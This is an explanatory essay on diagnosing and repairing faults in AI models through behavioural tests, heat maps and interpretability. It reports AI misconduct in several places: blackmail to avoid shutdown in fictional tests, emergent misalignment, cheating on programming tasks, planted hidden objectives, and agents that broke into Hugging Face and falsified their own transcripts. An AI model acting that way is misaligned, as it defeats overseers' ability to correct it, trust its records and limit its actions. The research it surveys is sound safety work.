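Anthropic has also tried to train a known fault out of its models. In its tests, some had behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Rates of such behaviour in older models reached 96%, according to CalcSnippets' *Anthropic Says It Taught Claude Why Misalignment Is Wrong* (2026). *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of correcting the fault.

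The most direct approach was to train the model on examples of good behaviour in cases like those in the test. In experiments on older Claude models, this improved scores on that test but not on separate audits of behaviour in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, showed a similar pattern. After training on artificial scenarios of this kind, it almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations very unlike its training. Those models differed from it in other ways, so the controlled experiments on older models are better evidence.

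Training the model to give advice worked better. In these examples the user, rather than the model, faces an ethical dilemma, and the model helps them think it through. This cut misbehaviour on the original test to about zero, and the model also did better on a broader audit. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of advice produced the same gain as 85 million tokens of test-like examples. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on stories about AI systems that behave well, together with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. This cut the misbehaviour to less than a third of its previous level.

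After a repair, a good score on the original test could mean that the model behaves better in general, or only that it has learned the right response to scenarios of that type. Both would produce the same score, so a developer who repeats only that test has no evidence that the repair worked more widely.

New and different scenarios can provide that evidence, if there are enough of them. Suppose the narrow training left a model misbehaving in 20% of unfamiliar situations. The chance that it would get through 20 of them without a failure is

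0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01

or about 1%, so a clean result would be good evidence against a fault that common. If the model misbehaved in only 1% of unfamiliar situations, the chance of a clean result would be 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, and the developer would probably miss the fault. Developers can also wear out a good audit. If they keep choosing whichever training method scores best on it, they are gradually fitting the model to the audit as well.

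The same applies to the pretrial network. If its developer adds the records of many people with short jail sentences to the training data and then shows that the network gets the original 30 missed cases right, the court learns very little. It needs results for people whose records the developer did not use to diagnose or repair the fault, preferably including some people from another county.

A successful repair doesn't prove what caused the fault either. Anthropic thinks the bad behaviour came mainly from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). If so, stories about well-behaved AI would be a sensible remedy, but they might also help if the real problem was that earlier training had included too few examples of good behaviour in such situations. Training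 one model with the suspect text and another without it, then comparing them, would test the cause more directly.

### Is troubleshooting impossible without interpretability?

These cases show that people can sometimes repair a model without following its calculation. OpenAI's fix might not count as a repair, since it only swapped a faulty model for an older one. But Kutasov and colleagues started from a fault that a behavioural test had revealed, changed the training data, and found less misbehaviour both on that test and on a separate audit. They did not show that the fault was completely gone, but programmers can rarely show that either when they fix complicated ordinary software.

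The weaker claim, that troubleshooting is harder without understanding the model, is better supported. OpenAI could not say which of its changes had caused the flattery, and AISI was left with two explanations for the attack. Developers can restore an old version without knowing the cause, since that undoes every change, but not knowing becomes a problem when they have to choose a repair. If Mythos 5 had learned to reason its way to convenient conclusions, Anthropic would need to change what its training rewards. If safety training had failed to carry over to long tasks, adding examples of such tasks might be enough. Without knowing which it was, the company could try both and test the results, but this would take more training and create more chances to break something else. Examining the network's internal activity might narrow the choice, but researchers would have to show that it does.

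Behavioural troubleshooting also requires access that few outsiders have. AISI could run each model hundreds of times, read its full chain of thought and switch off its safeguards, whereas a defendant usually cannot rerun a risk assessment even once. If the dispute is about a single fact, however, the vendor could rerun the assessment once with the corrected record to show how much that fact changed the score, without disclosing the formula.

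## Do explanations of single decisions help people catch a model's errors?

Someone who cannot rerun a model may still receive an explanation of its output. A doctor might see coloured patches on an X-ray, and a loan applicant might get a list of the main factors in the decision. Post hoc explanations like these have helped researchers who could compare many cases and experiment on the model. There is much less evidence that they help a person who has to judge one output.

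### How the explanations are made

Many methods start from the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. For a photograph, a program calculates the gradient for every pixel and colours the pixels where it is largest, producing a heat map (or saliency map). Other methods assign each input a share of the output. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) defines several methods of both kinds.

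The two-unit network from earlier is small enough to work through by hand. Its inputs were j (a prior jail sentence) and c (a pending charge):

score = max(0, 2j + c) + max(0, j + 3c − 2)

A man with both a jail sentence and a pending charge scores 5. Both units are active for him, so the gradient is 2 + 1 = 3 for the jail sentence and 1 + 3 = 4 for the pending charge. The charge seems to matter more, but the two gradients add up to 7, not to his score of 5.

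A method called integrated gradients fixes this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline case to the actual one. Suppose the baseline is a person with neither entry, and both inputs rise together from 0 to 1. The first unit is active all the way, but the second only for the last half. The shares are

jail sentence: 2 + ½ × 1 = 2.5

pending charge: 1 + ½ × 3 = 2.5

and they add up to 5. Now the two entries look equally important. If the baseline is instead a person who already has a jail sentence, the method divides up only the difference between the two scores, and all of it goes to the charge.

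A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have led to a different result. In the earlier example, where the office detains anyone who scores 5, the man has two counterfactuals, because removing either entry would free him.

| Method | Jail sentence | Pending charge |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline with neither entry | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline with a jail sentence | 0 | 3 |
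| Drop in score if the entry is removed | 3 | 3 |

All four rows are correct answers to different questions. A defendant who receives only one cannot tell that another method would have ranked the factors differently.

### Shortcuts that heat maps exposed

The best-known successes are several years old and involve image classifiers far smaller than today's leading models. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a deep network with an older kind of model on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both were very good at recognising horses. The researchers made heat maps by passing each model's output back through the model until every pixel had a score. The network's maps centred on the horse and rider, while the older model's centred on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures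 had a tag naming their source that nobody had noticed before.

The researchers tested this suspicion by editing pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older model's "horse" result but barely changed the network's. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

The deep network had its own shortcut, which was harder to find. It accepted only square images, so the software padded the edges of the others, and in aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use this padding to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers missed the shortcut when they looked through heat maps for all 20 categories in the collection. They found it only after a program grouped the maps by similarity, and they confirmed it by changing the padding.

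The second success was in medicine. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several teams trained networks to detect the disease in chest X-rays, taking the positive images from one source and the negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built networks the same way, using 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. On X-rays from hospitals in Spain, the networks lost half of their predictive performance, and simpler models did no better.

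Heat maps suggested why, as they often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, or the corners of the image, though they sometimes highlighted the lungs. The team also trained a second system to create counterfactual images by making negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. It changed the lungs, but it also frequently added or removed the letters. The researchers then swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray, and the network's predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative one rose about a million-fold. Only 4 of 1,000 swaps of random patches had a larger effect.

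DeGrave and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not use such models without explanations of this kind. Their case only partly supports this. Tests on the Spanish X-rays had already shown that something was wrong. The researchers also knew that the source of each image matched the diagnosis perfectly, so they had good reason to look for differences between the sources. Some of these were visible when they averaged the images in each collection. Still, explanations can reveal a shortcut that a test at a new hospital may miss. The networks also used the patient's position, which differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, so this shortcut could have raised their scores in Spain as well.

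### Heat maps that barely depend on the model

A heat map that picks out the right object looks convincing. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such maps reflect what a network has learned. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. This destroys its ability to recognise anything, so a useful heat map should change a great deal. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change, but those from Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same.

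In another test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of their training set but did no better than chance on new images. Some of the heat maps still traced the handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. An edge detector, which finds outlines without using any trained model, produced very similar pictures.

Methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel's value have a related problem. A black pixel has a value of zero, so its score is always zero, and a bright object on a black background shows up on the map whatever the network's weights are. Integrated gradients behaves similarly with a black baseline. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised much of a network, although the signs of the scores no longer matched the original ones.

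*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that these results depend on the task. If a picture contains one object, almost any map will highlight it. The paper instead used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and their maps differed from those of a random network. Failing the original test therefore does not make a method useless, but a doctor or judge who receives one map can't run either test.

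Even a heat map that depends on the network's weights can leave out what matters most, which is how the network used the parts of the image that the map highlights. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows two heat maps for one photograph of a dog. One marks the evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", but they look essentially the same. Rudin complains that researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem.

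Rudin also argues that explanations of black boxes must sometimes be wrong, because a perfectly faithful one could replace the model. In her example, the news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS scores with a formula that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, so such a formula could fit the scores well even if COMPAS never used race. This is a strong argument against treating an approximation as the model's own reasoning. It is weaker against a counterfactual that somebody has checked by rerunning the model, because that counterfactual is true of the model, though incomplete.

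### Finding a fault that nobody has named

The researchers in the horse and COVID-19 studies did not know beforehand which shortcut they would find. To test how well explanations work in that situation, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted shortcuts themselves (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). For example, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to estimate bone age. They counted a model as faulty if adding the tag to the other images moved more than 85% of them into the pre-puberty group, and as sound if it moved fewer than 10%.

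When the researchers gave the faulty network an X-ray with a tag, the heat map usually highlighted the tag. But an engineer who does not suspect the tag may look only at X-rays without one, and the maps for those X-rays did not clearly indicate a problem. The maps also produced false alarms. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. Maps from faulty networks scored between 0.65 and 0.81, depending on the method, but maps from sound networks, which did not use the tag, still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. When the shortcut was a blurred background, the methods did not reliably reveal it, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

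They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. The scale ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants received a warning about possible shortcuts. The table shows the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
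|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Concept scores measure how much the output depends on a feature the user chose in advance, such as a tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked for people without a warning. Heat maps and concept scores did lower these people's median rating of the faulty model from 4 to 3, but 3 is the middle of the scale and would be unlikely to stop a release. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rated the model unfavorably.

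*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the conclusion and argues that some methods may detect unknown shortcuts. But even if a program can measure a difference between a sound model's explanations and a faulty one's, a hospital usually has just one model and does not know which kind it is.

People may miss faults even when the explanation is exact. In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) gave 42 people with experience of business decisions a model that predicted bicycle rentals. The model was readable by design, with graphs showing exactly how each factor changed the prediction. The researchers had trained it on too little data, so that it made odd mistakes such as predicting more rentals in high winds. They told participants that the model was imperfect and let them practise with feedback. Participants then chose correctly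 where the model was most wrong 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Their own predictions were off by 99 rentals on average, and the model's by 121. All participants saw the graphs, so their greater accuracy might have come from the feedback or from common sense about cycling.

### Doctors and other users with one output

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), the largest of these experiments with professionals, examined the effect of a biased model. It randomised 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states. Each read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. After two cases without AI, they saw three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one.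 About half of the clinicians (226) also saw heat maps.

Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with heat maps. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them. The difference of 2.3 points (after rounding) has a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heat maps might have helped somewhat or done slight harm. Even a 7.2-point improvement would not have offset the 11.3-point drop.

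One biased model gave patients aged 80 or older a high likelihood of pneumonia. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the model's heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. To catch the fault, a clinician had to realise that the model was in effect using the bones as a proxy for the patient's age. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. An auditor could have found the same fault without heat maps by sorting a few hundred predictions by age.

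Heat maps may not add much to a good model either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias.

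More recent experiments have tested the written explanations that language models produce. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, some with help from GPT-4, now an old model. Radiologists who saw a step-by-step explanation were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw GPT-4's standard answer, which had little or no explanation.

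The detailed results of Spitzer and colleagues' study don't support their claim that explanations helped physicians find and correct the model's errors. When both the diagnosis and the reasoning were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step explanations and 30.6% with the standard answer. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its steps (80% of cases against 75%). The advantage of step-by-step explanations remained after adjusting for this, so they may have helped by persuading radiologists to accept correct diagnoses. Radiologists given a list of five possible diagnoses did worse, following a wrong first choice 80% of the time when the reasoning was also wrong.

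Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, found something similar among non-professionals. They showed 125 high-school graduates AI answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, and half of the answers were wrong. Without an explanation, participants accepted 60% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones. An argument for the answer raised these figures to 74% and 58%. Participants rated this argument the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards.

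Participants did better when they saw arguments both for and against the answer, accepting 68% of the right answers and 47% of the wrong ones. This is promising, but each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers, so a seven-point gap could easily be chance.

People also seem to struggle to notice what an explanation leaves out. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), participants read chains of reasoning with deliberate flaws, and missing steps were the hardest to detect. Participants who trusted the model more found fewer errors.

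Other studies are more encouraging. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, cites one in which clinicians who saw explanations were better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. In a fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people could compare the AI's explanation with the evidence, and one participant reported spotting errors in the AI's logic this way. Participants said they used the explanations somewhat less when the AI was wrong (48% of the time) than when it was right (56%).

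### Searching for a fault and judging one result

Lapuschkin's and DeGrave's teams used heat maps to decide what to test next. They had thousands of images and could edit a picture and run the model again, so a misleading map would have led only to a failed experiment. The clinicians in Jabbour's study saw one patient's map at a time and could not test it. Warnings and training might reduce that disadvantage, but the recent experiments tested doctors, business staff and lay people, so they do not show how much explanations help developers looking for faults.

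In a criminal case, a defence expert with access to the model and a few hundred files could work much as those researchers did. The expert could use attribution scores to choose which entries to change first, then rerun the model to see whether they mattered. But the defendant usually has only his own result. A list of factors may alert him to a wrong fact, such as a pending charge he does not have, but if the list leaves out the wrong entry, he may never think to check it. If he objects to how the model weighed correct facts, the list is weak evidence, because another explanation method could have produced different weights from the same model.

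## Can researchers diagnose and repair large models by examining their internals?

Heat maps and lists of factors relate a model's output to its input. Someone with access to the model's weights can also examine the calculation in between, by recording the numbers that each layer passes on and changing them while the model runs. Mechanistic interpretability is research that uses such methods to identify what a network's internal parts represent and compute. Most of it now concerns large language models, where it has produced a few convincing diagnoses and many disappointing results.

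### Reading a network and changing it

Researchers record a network's activations, the numbers its units output, on many inputs and look for a pattern that correlates with some concept. They then alter that pattern while the network runs and check whether the output changes as they predicted.

The two-unit network from earlier can illustrate all of this. Its score is the sum of units A and B, which output these numbers for the four possible defendants:

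| Defendant | Unit A | Unit B | A − B | Score (A + B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Jail sentence only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Pending charge only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

An investigator might notice that A − B is 0 for everyone without a jail sentence and at least 1 for everyone with one. A weighted sum of activations that detects a concept is called a linear probe, and the combination of units it measures is called a direction. This probe classifies everyone correctly, so the investigator might conclude that the network uses the direction to take account of jail sentences.

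An intervention shows that the network does not use A − B to compute the score. For the man with only a pending charge, both units output 1. If the investigator raises A by a half and lowers B by a half, A − B becomes 1, the same as for a man with both a pending charge and a jail sentence. But the score stays at 2 instead of rising to 5, as it would if he really had a jail sentence, because the network adds the units and the two changes cancel out.

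A different direction passes the test. On average, a jail sentence raises A by 2 and B by 0.5. Adding those amounts to anyone's activations, which researchers call steering, raises the score by 2.5. The true effect of a jail sentence is 2 or 3 points, depending on the pending charge, so this direction influences the score but only approximates how the network treats jail sentences.

The same problem arises in a large model, whose activations may contain information that has no bearing on a particular answer. Finding a concept there therefore does not show that it caused an error. The evidence is much stronger if suppressing a direction in the activations removes the fault and adding it to a sound model produces the fault. Even then, a large enough change in any direction will disturb a network, so careful researchers also test random directions for comparison. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues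 (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of a network whose weights are random. Their title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which a standard analysis found apparent signs of emotion in a dead salmon.

In a large model, researchers rarely know which directions to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that proposes some. It learns to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of patterns from a large dictionary:

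activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is its strength. "Sparse" means that nearly all the strengths are zero for any piece of text. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is strongest and give it a name. The name is their interpretation and may be wrong.

### Persona features in GPT-4o

Researchers at OpenAI used such a dictionary to investigate a fault called emergent misalignment. When they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice about one subject, it began to behave badly on others. A version trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

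In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) recorded activations on 44 test questions before and after the bad training. They ranked the dictionary's 2.1 million features by how much each one's activation had increased, steered the original model with 1,000 of the highest-ranked, and kept the ten that produced the most misbehaviour. The strongest of these was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the badly trained versions reduced such answers. They limited the steering so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

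These experiments support an explanation of why the fault spread. GPT-4o had probably learned to imitate many kinds of character, including villains, from its original training text. Strengthening its imitation of villains was one way to fit the examples of bad car advice, but this would also make it give bad advice about money.

The feature also gave an early warning. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, while the model still scored 0% on the misbehaviour test. Misbehaviour appeared when 25% of the health-advice examples or 75% of the computer-code examples were bad. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model scored 0% on the same test, but other tests showed it had become more deceptive.

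Wang and colleagues repaired a model trained on insecure code by training it further on good examples, for 35 steps of four examples each, without altering the feature directly. Misbehaviour on the 44 questions fell to 0.1%, a single ambiguous answer, with secure code and to 0.5% with correct health advice. On a broader set of questions, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some kinds had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. The health advice seems to have stopped the model from generalising from insecure code to other misbehaviour, without removing its tendency to write insecure code.

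A developer who knew only that the training examples were bad could have tried the same repair. Examining the model's internals explained how a narrow fault became a broad one, and it could have alerted the developer before the behavioural test did.

Later work supports the explanation. *Persona Features* compared models before and after they went wrong, so the persona it found might have been a by-product of the bad training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) instead extracts a persona direction before any misaligned model exists, then intervenes on it and compares the results with random controls. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that features for sarcasm, manipulation, role play and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions grew stronger in all the models it covers. But most of the features with the largest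 changes had no apparent connection with misbehaviour, and an investigator who did not already know what was wrong would have had to pick out the relevant ones.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was fairly easy. They already knew what the misbehaviour was, could reproduce it at will, and had a copy of the model from just before it went wrong.

### Looking for a fault that someone has hidden

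In 2025, Anthropic tested how well researchers could find a fault in a language model without knowing in advance what it was. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues) describes the experiment, in which a separate group planted the fault. The model had a single hidden motivation that it was trained to keep secret. This motivation produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the motivation.

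Four teams are too few to show which methods work, and people cannot play again once they know the answer. Anthropic therefore repeated the game with AI agents as the investigators. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools won 13% of the time. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agents, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

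Interpretability tools and the search of the training data were both key to winning. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the earlier tools succeeded by helping the investigator trace the odd behaviour to the training data responsible for it. An outsider with the weights but not the data could not have completed that last step.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They planted one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, in each of 56 models, and trained the models not to admit to it. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of up to ten guesses was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best addition was a black-box method, in which a second model wrote many varied openings for the model under investigation to continue. This raised the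 success rate to 58.0%. No tool that used the model's internals did as well, and steering the model toward honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the fault. Internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in one group of models that had learned the fault from invented documents describing the behaviour, but the tools made almost no difference in models that had learned it from sample conversations. Sheshadri and colleagues borrowed the document method from the 2025 experiment, so the human teams may have faced one of the easier kinds of fault.

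The comparison may also understate how useful the tools are. The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and it sometimes got useful evidence from a tool but failed to guess correctly. A specialist might have done better with the same evidence.

### Trouble with sparse autoencoders

The choice of internal tool also matters. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful requests, including ones that users had disguised to get round a model's safety training. They compared the autoencoders with linear probes, using about 4,000 training examples and a separate set of 3,850 with new disguises.

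The probes were almost perfect on both sets. A single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples. About twenty features together could, but they did clearly worse than the probe on the new disguises. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe that used the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than one that used the activations themselves, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost relevant information. The team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

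This result counts against only one way of examining a model's internals, since the linear probe reads the same activations. But a probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect, so developers can build one only for a fault they already have in mind. Sparse autoencoders need no labels, so they may still help to generate ideas. The DeepMind team used them to find a flaw in its own data, where harmful and harmless requests differed in trivial formatting, such as whether they ended in a bracket. Their advantage is doubtful even here, because Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, achieved similar results on such problems with simpler methods.

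Nobody has a list of a real model's true features to check a dictionary against. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading designs tested recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, even though their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data.

This criticism doesn't undermine OpenAI's diagnosis, because steering with the toxic persona feature had the predicted effect, and that result doesn't depend on the quality of the rest of the dictionary. It would be much riskier to conclude that a model has no such fault because researchers found no feature for it.

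### Does a model's written reasoning report what drove its answer?

If a model's chain of thought accurately recorded what drove its answer, investigators could diagnose errors by reading it and would need to examine activations much less.

Researchers usually test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful by planting a hint. They give the model a multiple-choice question with a remark suggesting that the answer is, say, C, then ask again without the remark. If the answer changes, the hint influenced it, and faithful reasoning should have mentioned the hint. If the model wrote only a subject-matter argument for C, its reasoning omitted the hint that changed its answer.

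Success in this test does not guarantee success elsewhere. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hase and Potts in which a training method gained 35 percentage points when the influence was a planted hint, but only 2 points on more general questions. Karvonen and colleagues looked for unexpected behaviour in response to ordinary prompts and tested what caused it by editing the prompts. Among models that write out their reasoning, they found many cases where the written reasoning did not make the cause easy to predict, and some where it was unfaithful.

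Written reasoning is still useful evidence. When Wang and colleagues rewarded reasoning models for giving bad advice, the models sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona in their reasoning, which fits what they had found in GPT-4o's activations. Investigators can treat such remarks as leads to test.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning may become less useful as models improve. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

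Models can also tamper with the record of what they did. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The blog post *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes a report on the incident by METR, an independent evaluator. The agents had researched how to falsify or delete their own transcripts, and METR found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR could not rule out having missed better falsifications.

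### Translating activations into text

Anthropic's newer approach, the natural language autoencoder, translates activations into ordinary language. It uses two extra copies of the model under investigation. One copy receives a set of activations and writes a description of them. The other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activations are close to the originals, so the description has to contain much of the same information.

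Anthropic reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and that the descriptions helped researchers find the training data that caused it. This fault arose by accident rather than being planted for an auditing game, so it is better evidence that the method can help with ordinary troubleshooting.

The method also helped when Anthropic repeated the hidden-motivation game without showing the investigator the training data that had implanted the motivation. The investigator won 12% to 15% of the time with the descriptions and less than 3% without them, even with other interpretability tools. This was a large improvement, but the investigator still failed in at least 85% of attempts.

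The descriptions can also reveal thoughts that the model did not write down. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, such as deleting important files, the descriptions indicated in 16% of cases that Claude suspected it was being tested, although it never wrote this.

It is hard to know when to believe the descriptions. Some refer to things that were never in the text, such as a phrase about wearing a white jacket. A reader can catch that mistake by checking the text, but cannot check a claim about the model's reasoning this way. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful, and they used independent methods to corroborate their findings. Producing the descriptions also takes too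 much computation to do for every word of a long transcript.

In a later test by some of the same researchers, three kinds of tool for reading a model's activations did not help AI agents predict its behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues collected mistakes that models make without anyone planting them. For instance, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The agents had to predict whether an edit like this would change the behaviour. Some saw only the conversation, while others could also consult a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder, or a model trained to answer questions about activations.

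The natural language autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant concept and the behaviour, but linked them causally for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. As with the probe in the two-unit network, reading activations shows what information is present but not what effect it has. The agents could not intervene on the activations, because that could have almost given away the answer, so the test does not rule out diagnosing models by combining reading with intervention. It does show that behavioural experiments are hard to beat when the investigator can run them, as a complete investigation of one behaviour cost about one or two dollars.

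At the end of 2026, Lindsey described Anthropic's position in similar terms. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce, while translation into text was proving tractable. Anthropic was already using tools based on such translation to monitor deployed models, but Lindsey wrote that these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### What an outside expert could do

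These methods could help answer questions that can't be settled by changing one entry in a file. Suppose a defendant suspects that a pretrial network infers his race from his address and record. Race is not among the network's inputs, so an expert cannot change it and compare the scores. But an expert with the weights and a few thousand labelled files could train a probe to find out whether the activations contain information about race, then steer the activations along the probe's direction to see whether the score changes. A clear effect would be good evidence for the defendant. If there were no effect, the network might still use race in a way that the probe had missed.

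Some of the new tools would not carry over to such a case. A natural language autoencoder depends on copies of a model that can generate text, so a network that only scores defendants or reads X-rays cannot describe its own activations. Probes and steering do not have this limitation.

Access is the larger obstacle, as it is with behavioural tests. OpenAI's team had the weights and the version of the model from before the fault, and the most successful auditors could search the training data. Anthropic has released its code and trained autoencoders for several models whose weights are public, so outsiders can do some of this work on those models. Vendors of commercial systems normally don't give defendants or patients access to the weights.

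Even official or invited investigators may not get enough access. The research groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in and had about 1,300 transcripts. According to Henry, METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not either.

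## What can a good test result hide?

A court or hospital without access to a vendor's weights or training data may still get a test result, such as 99% accuracy on cases the developer held back from training. This figure estimates how often the system will be right on new cases from the same source, with the same mix of case types. It does not show which cases the system gets wrong, or why it gets the others right.

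### What a clean test proves

A system that rarely errs can, as noted earlier, get through a test without a mistake. If its true error rate is p and the n test cases are independent of one another, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the error rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this bound the rule of three because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 cases without an error, the upper bound on the error rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At that rate, a system that scored 50,000 people a year would make about 50 mistakes each year.

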